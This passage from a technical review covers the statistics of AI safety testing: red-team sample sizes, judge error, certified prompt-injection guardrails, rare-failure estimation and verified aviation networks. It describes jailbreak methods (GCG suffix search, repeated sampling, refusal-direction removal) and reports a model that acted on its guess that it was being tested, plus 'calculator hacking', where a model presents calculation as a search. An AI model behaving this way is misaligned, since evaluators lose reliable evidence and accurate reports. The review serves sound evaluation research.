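| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that a tester could run at most 100,000 independent trials. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from that many trials cannot halve the odds that a harm occurs at rate p rather than at half of p. Halving the odds is a low standard, and for a 100-fold reduction p must be at least about 9 in 100,000. A tester who could run 10 million independent trials would lower both thresholds by a factor of 100. Comparing p with a rate of zero, instead of with half of p, would only halve the number of trials needed.

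Kaur also concludes that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence. But in this example both results favor the safer hypothesis, because a 1% rate predicts about five failures and the lower rate it is compared with predicts between two and three. The comparison gives no reason to discount a failure when the question is whether a model can produce something catastrophic at all. One reproduced example shows that it can, and no number of clean trials can rule out that possibility.

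### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

The same formula works for skilled red-teaming if q₁ is the chance that the red team succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n failed campaigns,

Λ = [ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]ⁿ.

In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. If the red team breaks 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third, and if it breaks 90% of both kinds, a failed campaign provides no evidence. An attack success rate of 90% is compatible with all these cases. A red team whose judge counts harmless answers as jailbreaks could have a high success rate and still barely distinguish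 unsafe models from acceptable ones.

Testers can measure q₁ by running the red team against a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Without that result, a failed campaign is hard to interpret. Anvil, Anthropic's automated attacker, outperformed human testers on biosecurity, which suggests that q₁ was low for the human campaign. Measuring q₀ is harder because testers need a model they already know is acceptable.

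A trial here is a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, changing each one in response to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial needs another attacker who starts from scratch. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

### How large current test suites are

Kaur applied these formulas to eight test suites of 250 to 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to keep false certification below 5% for a model with a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough for a model with a rate of 0.1%. StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, would give the latter model a clean result 73% of the time.

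Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The tester would detect that drop 23% of the time with AdvBench and 19% of the time with HarmBench, which has 400 prompts.

This audit takes only the suite sizes from the benchmarks and assumes the harm rates. The largest suite, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. The smallest, XSTest, uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too often. Neither tries to elicit harm, so the audit probably overstates how much testing the eight suites provide. Kaur also reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

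### Sampled prompts and chosen prompts

When a red-team test finds no harm, the sample-size formulas bound the probability that a prompt drawn from the test distribution produces harm, but an attacker needs only one prompt that does.

Random testing can miss failures that an attacker can find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes that could be added to a prompt. If only one in 10⁵⁰ jailbroke the model, random testing would almost certainly never find one, but 10⁵⁰ working suffixes would still exist. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to search for them, so its chance of success depends little on how common they are. A robustness certificate for an image classifier avoids this problem because its proof covers every input in the perturbation set.

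An attacker can also exploit randomness in the model's answers by repeating a prompt. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 299 tries. A very low limit on the success rate would protect against some repetition. If each attempt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is at most one in a thousand. However, this holds only if the attacker's prompts come from the distribution that the developer tested.

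Benchmarks do not represent ordinary users either. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since the benchmark prompts were written to be harmful. A comparison with real attack traffic would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection. A company could sample its own logs to get a valid upper limit on how often its recent users received harmful answers, but that limit would not cover new attacks.

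### Correcting for dependent prompts

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model tends to treat them alike. If each template produces m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, the n prompts contain about as much information as

n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 153, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. This is an approximation. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates.

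The 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw one. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The harm rate per response, which is more relevant to users, is therefore unknown.

### Correcting for judge errors

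A clean result also depends on the judge noticing harm. If the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs, the upper limit on the harmful-output rate for 520 clean prompts rises from 0.57% to 0.72%. If it catches half, the limit is 1.15%. If the developer cannot put a lower limit on the share the judge catches, the clean result gives no upper limit on the harmful-output rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. People labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases and probably made the four judges look worse. This also left out every harmful response that judge had missed. The study is good evidence that false alarms inflate attack success rates, but it cannot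 show how often judges miss harmful responses.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of judge labels. Suppose the judge catches a share c of failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable responses. If the developer tolerates a failure rate of t, a model exactly at that limit would have a flagged share of

f + (c − f)t.

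The model passes only if the share of responses the judge flags is below this value by more than a margin for sampling error in c, f and the share itself.

For example, suppose c is 90%, measured on 100 harmful responses, f is 10%, measured on 400 harmless ones, and the judge labels 10,000 more. With a tolerance of 5%, the formula gives 14%, and the margin at 95% confidence lowers the passing threshold to about 11.6%. A model that fails 1% of the time would usually pass, since the judge would flag about 10.8% of its responses. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the threshold falls to 7.6%. Even a model that never failed would then be very unlikely to pass, because the judge would wrongly flag about 10% of its responses.

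People can remove false alarms by rechecking every flagged response, but they must also check unflagged ones for missed harm. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities, because the error rates of the judge that flags responses may differ from one agent to another. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no harm, they can conclude that at most about 0.1% of unflagged responses are harmful. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3 million human judgments, however many responses the judge had screened.

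### Models that recognize tests

A larger sample does not help if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, found signs of such suspicion in 19% of single-turn hazardous episodes with visible reasoning and in 6% of longer ones. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of its others.

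The difference does not prove that suspicion made the model safer, because an obviously dangerous task may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. Suspicion can also make the model less safe. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to go ahead with a risky pour, and did so.

Kaur points out that if a model infers it is being tested and follows one policy throughout, all the trials depend on that single inference. Adding more prompts then gives better evidence of how the model behaves in tests, but little evidence of how it behaves in use.

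The available corrections for test awareness are weak. Testers can set aside episodes where the model mentions a test, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge of evaluations may make models safer even when they don't mention it. The paper also describes work in which researchers directly changed models' test awareness. This changed safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models, so there is no standard adjustment.

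### Choosing a guardrail with a certified miss rate

Sampling bounds are more useful for choosing between versions of a system when a developer has labeled examples of the inputs it will face. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies them to guardrails made by giving a general-purpose language model written instructions, called a system prompt, to answer "BLOCK" or "ALLOW". The guardrail gives no score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and must change the prompt's wording instead. The aim is to let through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit, with 90% confidence.

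The simpler method, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts and tests each on labeled attacks that were not used to write them. It computes a Clopper–Pearson limit for each candidate, dividing the 10% risk of error by 20 to allow for the number of candidates. Among those that meet the limit, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. With this correction, a perfect record on 903 attacks supports a limit of about 0.6%, and one on 149 attacks supports 3.5%.

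CRISP instead rewrites prompts over 20 rounds, using the results of earlier checks. Repeated checks on the same data could produce a prompt that passes by luck, which is the weakness in Badshah and colleagues' uncorrected cutoffs. CRISP therefore rejects a prompt if its limit on the training data is too high. Otherwise it checks the prompt against the certification data, but the check returns only confirmation that it succeeded or a rounded estimate. Each check uses up part of the allowed risk of error.

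These results are for GPT-4o-mini on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in documents:

| Method | Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed in testing | Harmless inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | None | 60% | 90% |
| GEPA, an ordinary prompt optimizer | None | 33% | 90% |
| CPS | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| CRISP | 10% | 2% | 58% |
| CPS | 20% | 12% | 86% |
| CRISP | 20% | 11% | 86% |
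| CPS | 30% | 25% | 88% |
| CRISP | 30% | 20% | 86% |

With a 10% limit, CPS was clearly the better choice here, but CRISP more often finds a prompt that qualifies. Across two models, two prompt-injection datasets and three limits, CRISP succeeded in all 12 cases and CPS in eight. Jawad and colleagues also ran CRISP on 50 random splits of the BIPIA data, and every certified prompt stayed within its limit. On average, the prompts missed 9% of attacks under a 20% limit and 15% under a 30% limit, so the bound is conservative but tight enough to guide the choice of prompt.

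The guarantee does not cover adaptive attackers, as Jawad and colleagues state. In a separate test, they tried up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. At most two of the 30 attacks got past the CRISP prompt with the 10% limit, while about 80% got past GEPA's prompt. This is encouraging, but two successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate of almost 20%, and the same CRISP prompt blocked 42% of harmless inputs. The variants also came from a fixed bank, so nobody adapted them to CRISP. Even without an adaptive attacker, limits of 10–30% are too loose for a guardrail that has to stop rare but catastrophic requests.

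### Attack success rates, expert hours and bounties

Most red-teaming reports give an attack success rate without a bound. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. One earlier paper reported success rates of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG against the same Llama 2 model. The GCG rate was based on one response per request. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses per request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge called that response harmful. With 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

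Repeating an unmodified request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

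Many of the 160 requests were also not clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. A high success rate on such requests does not show that a model is unsafe.

Judge errors can make equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the reported attack success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more harm on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting judge accuracy separately for each system and attack.

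These criticisms apply to rates, not to finding individual failures. A red team that finds a working jailbreak has proved that one exists, and developers can fix it without knowing how common such jailbreaks are. Expert attackers are better suited to finding failures than a random sample of prompts is, because they can follow up on partial successes.

Expert hours and bounties are harder to interpret when nobody succeeds. A tester who spends 40 hours refining one idea has not run 40 independent trials. A developer could instead count people. None of the roughly 183 participants in Anthropic's bounty for its prototype classifiers found a universal jailbreak. If they were a random sample of possible attackers working independently, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share who could succeed with similar effort would be 1.6%. But volunteers are not a random sample, and even a 1.6% limit would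 allow up to 160 successes among 10,000 attackers, any of whom could publish a working method for others to use.

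## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations. A developer who tests it on a million conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but the model will fail about 100 times in a billion conversations after deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

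Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe in testing, instead of counting them. A language model usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Failures may be rare because few prompts can cause them, because those prompts rarely do, or both.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

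Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest values, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set of 100 to 1,000.
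2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each one is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

A straight line on this plot means that

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where the fit determines C and k. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that the upper end of most distributions approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is straight.

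For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third, to 2.67, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will produce harm about 0.2% of the time. If it falls by a third once more, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will do so about 1.7% of the time.

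In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They extrapolated from 100 to 1,000 prompts up to 10,000 to 90,000, at most three orders of magnitude. The predicted maximum was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

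These errors are large for a release decision, and the forecasts come without margins of error. But a developer who sees no failures in testing would otherwise have no forecast at all. Extrapolation is a harder problem, because real deployments lie far outside the tested range. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on the plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and the slope of the line depends on ten points. The formula also makes the highest elicitation probability approach 100% as n grows, so it can't describe a model whose risk levels off below that.

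### Sampling from a less safe copy

Small elicitation probabilities are difficult to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers instead randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, a judge model classified at least one answer as harmful for 74% of the requests.

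To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by finding the direction in its internal values that is associated with refusing, then partly removing it. They sample k answers from the copy and estimate the original's harm probability as

(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 if the judge calls answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and q is the copy's. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight, which corrects for the copy writing it too often. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives one in five. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of around 1/2,000, and the formula returns one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original, a tester would see no harm 95% of the time.

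In their tests, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs, provided the copy can produce every answer the original can, but a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the copy produces only once in a million tries. Nearly every run of 500 samples will miss that kind and give an estimate of half the true risk, and nothing in the data will reveal the error. A run that includes one such answer will give it a weight of 50 and produce an estimate of about 10%, a thousand times too high.

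Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by mixing the copy with the original and searching for the mixture with the least variable estimates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that such a search needs samples in which the harm has already occurred. The accuracy checks also exclude the cases where the method would be most useful, because they compare the estimates with counts from 10,000 plain samples and leave out every request for which the count was zero. Some of the reported probabilities are as low as five in a trillion, too low to confirm by sampling.

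An independent test of importance sampling in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) found average errors of 31%, 44% and 129% on three categories of harmful request. But the unsafe copy used in the test gave harmful answers to the disinformation request only 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original model. This part of the test is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to choose an unsafe copy than of how well importance sampling works.

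In a fairer test, which used story writing, the original model wrote toxic text about once in 80,000 tries, and the copy did so 45% of the time. The method still returned an estimate of zero in 11% of runs. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity after sampling. Reusing the samples gave an estimate 58% too low, because the copy had been tuned to the old definition.

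Their alternative generates text only with the original model. It pauses partway through a batch of answers, groups the unfinished ones by the model's internal values, and makes extra copies of those in rarely visited groups. It divides the answers' statistical weights so that each group's total stays the same, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the grouping is useless. When the definition of toxicity was widened, the best versions gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate. On the prompt with the one-in-80,000 rate, the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, a much smaller reduction than Angell and colleagues report for theirs.

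### Rare triggers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often random prompts make a model output a particular token, when the model always picks its most probable token. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, while measuring the true probabilities for comparison took 4.3 billion runs.

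One approach, importance sampling, favored prompts that made the target token more likely. Another, activation extrapolation, recorded the model's internal state on ordinary prompts, split each state into two parts, and recombined parts from different prompts. This turns n states into n² artificial ones, but assumes the two parts are independent. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate overall.

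Importance sampling fails when the search finds no prompt that triggers the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. The paper suggests choosing a method based on how harmful each kind of error would be, so an auditor worried about catastrophe might prefer the overestimate. The experiments used small transformers and single-token outputs.

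The probability of some rare behaviors can be estimated in leading commercial models without access to their weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were to write excessively long answers when prompted with artificial strings of tokens. Their method raises a threshold in stages. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and a tenth of those pass the third, the final event has a probability of one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 queries. Eshra and colleagues state that the results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

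### Adding up harmful branches

All these methods produce estimates that could be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a guaranteed bound for a single prompt. It treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The model assigns a probability to every token, so multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability that an answer begins with those tokens.

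Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sure" 0.1% of the time, and 30% of those answers go on to name a forbidden ingredient. Finding this one branch proves that the probability of harm is at least 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.03%. Different branches represent different answers, so their probabilities add, and anything the search missed can only raise the total. The search can therefore follow any rule of thumb and stop at any time without making the bound false.

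Nazeri and colleagues' search expands branches that are probable and whose internal values resemble those of known harmful answers. When the judge flags an unfinished answer, the search adds that branch's probability to the total and stops exploring it. This requires a judge that would still flag the answer however it continued. A keyword list does this, since later text can't remove a word. A judge that reads for meaning might not, because an answer can later retract or correct an earlier statement. The printed pseudocode omits a step that removes each finished branch, which an implementation needs to avoid counting the branch twice.

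The table gives their results for seven experiments, with the model choosing among its 20 most probable tokens at each step. Two of the experiments used the same explosives prompt on different Llama models. The last two columns give the ends of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from plain sampling. Each method could generate up to 1,000 tokens, enough for only about 10 to 100 sampled answers.

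| Model and subject of prompt | Proven lower bound | Lower limit from sampling | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wi-Fi hacking | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosives | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.06% | 13% |
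| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.7% | 24% |

In the first five experiments, sampling found no harm, but the tree search proved that some was possible. The other two show how loose the proven lower bound can be. In the last one, 10% of sampled answers counted as harmful, while the proven bound was below one in a quadrillion. With less random settings, some bounds were as low as 10⁻³⁹, which is too low to be useful in practice.

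### Why a lower bound cannot certify safety

A proven lower bound sets a minimum on how dangerous a model is, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. A tiny lower bound is not evidence of safety, because the search may have missed dangerous behavior. Phi-4's lower bound on explosives is ten million times smaller than Llama 3.2 3B's, but this does not show that Phi-4 is safer.

In principle, the program could get an upper bound from the same tree by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. This is infeasible for long answers. The program can count a whole branch as harmful once a forbidden word appears, but it must follow an answer to the end to count it as harmless, because a forbidden word could still appear later. To prove a harm rate below one in a million, it would need complete harmless answers with a combined probability above 99.9999%. If each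 of 128 tokens had only two equally likely options, it would have to add up more than 10³⁸ answers.

Upper limits therefore still come from sampling. For a single prompt they can be fairly tight, because the tester controls the randomness and can make the trials independent. The limits in the table are wide mostly because few answers were sampled. A million harmless answers to the explosives prompt from Llama 3.2 3B would lower the upper limit to 3.7 in a million, only about nine times the proven lower bound.

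Importance sampling can't provide the same assurance with fewer samples unless the tester knows something about which answers are harmful. The unsafe copy might almost never write some kind of harmful answer, and only samples from the original model would reveal it. A bound that holds for every possible kind of harm can therefore be no tighter than the original model's samples allow. The savings that Angell and colleagues report apply to the estimate, not to a guarantee.

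A lower bound can refute a safety claim. If a developer says that a model answers a certain request harmfully less than once in a billion times, a proven lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ disproves the claim. The search also returns the harmful answers it found, which developers can use in training.

### Judges and prompts

Each method gives a number for a particular definition of harm and a particular source of prompts:

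| Method | Assumption about prompts | Assumption about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution | In most tests, the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword stands for harm |
| Angell and colleagues | The prompt is given | A judge model's verdict counts as correct |
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts come from a fully specified random process | Harm is the output of one particular token, so there is no judging error |
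| Nazeri and colleagues | The prompt is given | A harmful beginning can't become harmless |

Judge errors matter more as failures get rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a prompt that never produces harm still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Some of the 74% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama may be such false alarms. An estimate of one in a billion is meaningful only if the judge's false-alarm rate is well below one in a billion, which nobody has shown for a judge model.

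Keyword lists are consistent, but they may detect something other than harm. The list for the Wi-Fi prompts includes "scapy", a common Python package for working with network traffic, and the list for bank robbery includes "fire". The proof then establishes how often a listed word appears. A refusal that mentions one would count as harmful, while useful instructions that avoid them all would not.

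Small changes in wording can change the probability of a harmful response so much that even a precise estimate or a perfect bound for one prompt gives almost no information about a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harm. For one question about spreading xenophobia, one paraphrase raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in eight million to 28%.

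They also used the paraphrases to accurately predict the worst risk among unseen prompts. But they split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, so different wordings of the same 309 questions appeared on both sides of the split. This is a much easier test than predicting what new users will ask. Jones and colleagues also did not test changes in the prompt distribution.

### Forecasts before a release

OpenAI has reported using a forecasting method before releases, but it relies on plain sampling. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last response, and having the new model write a replacement. Graders then count the unwanted behaviors. OpenAI says the results have informed mitigations and deployment decisions.

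Across several GPT-5-series models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and an actual rate of 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and OpenAI expects to reduce these differences. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were more accurate for behaviors whose rates changed substantially.

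The method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI says those still require red-teaming, adversarial tests and targeted analysis. None of the papers on extreme-value forecasting, importance sampling or tree search reports that a developer used the paper's method to decide whether to release a model, even though Anthropic researchers wrote one of them.

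## Guarantees obtained by restricting the system

Nobody has proved a useful upper limit on harm for a general-purpose language model that answers any prompt. Engineers have had more success when they restricted the system to make a proof possible. They gave a network only a few inputs, limited how much a model could learn from any one piece of text, or fixed an agent's plan before it read anything an attacker might have written. Each restriction makes one property provable but reduces what the system can do.

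### Collision avoidance with 45 small networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of possible midair collisions. ACAS Xu, a newer system of this kind for unmanned aircraft, advises horizontal turns. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. But a network also gives advice for encounters that fall between the table's entries, where a dangerous error might go unnoticed. Even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work could not rule out such an error.

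*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified a prototype with 45 networks. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

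With so few inputs, engineers can state precisely what the network should do. "The other aircraft is close and directly ahead" describes a range of distances and angles, whereas nobody can write a formula for every photograph of a cat. A proof can therefore cover a whole region of possible encounters, while an image certificate covers only images close to one photograph. The proof can also show that the advice follows the rule, not just that it stays the same when the inputs change slightly.

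To check a rule, Reluplex searches for an encounter that breaks it. The network's weighted sums are linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can handle them efficiently. The ReLUs are not linear, and treating each one as two cases could produce 2³⁰⁰ problems. Reluplex instead gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one by one and splits a neuron into cases, as branch-and-bound does, only after repairing it five times. Often, only about a tenth of the neurons had to be split.

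| Rule | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never ranks last | 36 | 1 proved, 35 broke the rule | 23 hours |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 for each rule | All proved | 11 hours |
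| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Broke the rule | 11 hours |
| Three other rules about consistent advice | 1 for each rule | All proved | 83 hours |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof and five ran out of time. Another 35 found networks that broke the second rule, but these networks were acceptable. The engineers had made the rule too strict, because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The remaining failure was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this error, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

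Later verifiers are much faster. In 2018, researchers at Columbia University reported that their program, ReluVal, was on average about 200 times as fast as Reluplex. In four hours it proved a property that Reluplex had failed to settle in more than five days. ReluVal splits the input ranges instead of the neurons, which is practical with five inputs but not with all the pixels of a photograph.

The main drawback of this guarantee is that the task must be narrow. Katz and colleagues reported initial results in which the networks saved memory without compromising safety and could sometimes outperform the table. Certified image classifiers, by contrast, lose much of their accuracy.

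Reluplex's proofs are not strictly sound because it computes with rounded numbers, although it corrects its calculations when the accumulated error exceeds one in a million. The proofs also cover only the network's advice. They do not establish that the sensors are accurate, that the aircraft turns as instructed, or that following the advice prevents a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an earlier one, which analyzed a lookup-table controller to look for regions where no collision can occur.

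### Aviation standards for machine learning

Formal proofs can already count toward approval of conventional aircraft software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the industry's main software standard, sets out when a proof can replace some of the testing. The equivalent rules for neural networks are still in preparation.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has issued a concept paper with guidance for "Level 1 and 2" machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It also commissioned a two-year project from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to identify concrete ways to demonstrate "learning assurance", meaning evidence that a trained model meets its requirements. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a separate study of how formal methods could contribute to that evidence.

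Binding rules take longer. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, builds on the concept paper. The agency opened its first proposal to three months of public comment in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

The industry is writing its own process standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, the European standards body, opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Its schedule sets a target of June 2027 for the supporting information and for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

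A developer can therefore offer a proof about a neural network as part of the evidence for approval, but there is not yet a settled rule for how much testing the proof would replace. The ACAS Xu networks have mostly served as a benchmark for new verifiers. Katz and colleagues described them as an early prototype, while development of ACAS Xu still centered on the lookup table.

### Differential privacy and ε

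A model can memorize parts of its training data, and attackers can sometimes extract them. Differential privacy limits this by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be a randomized training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ.

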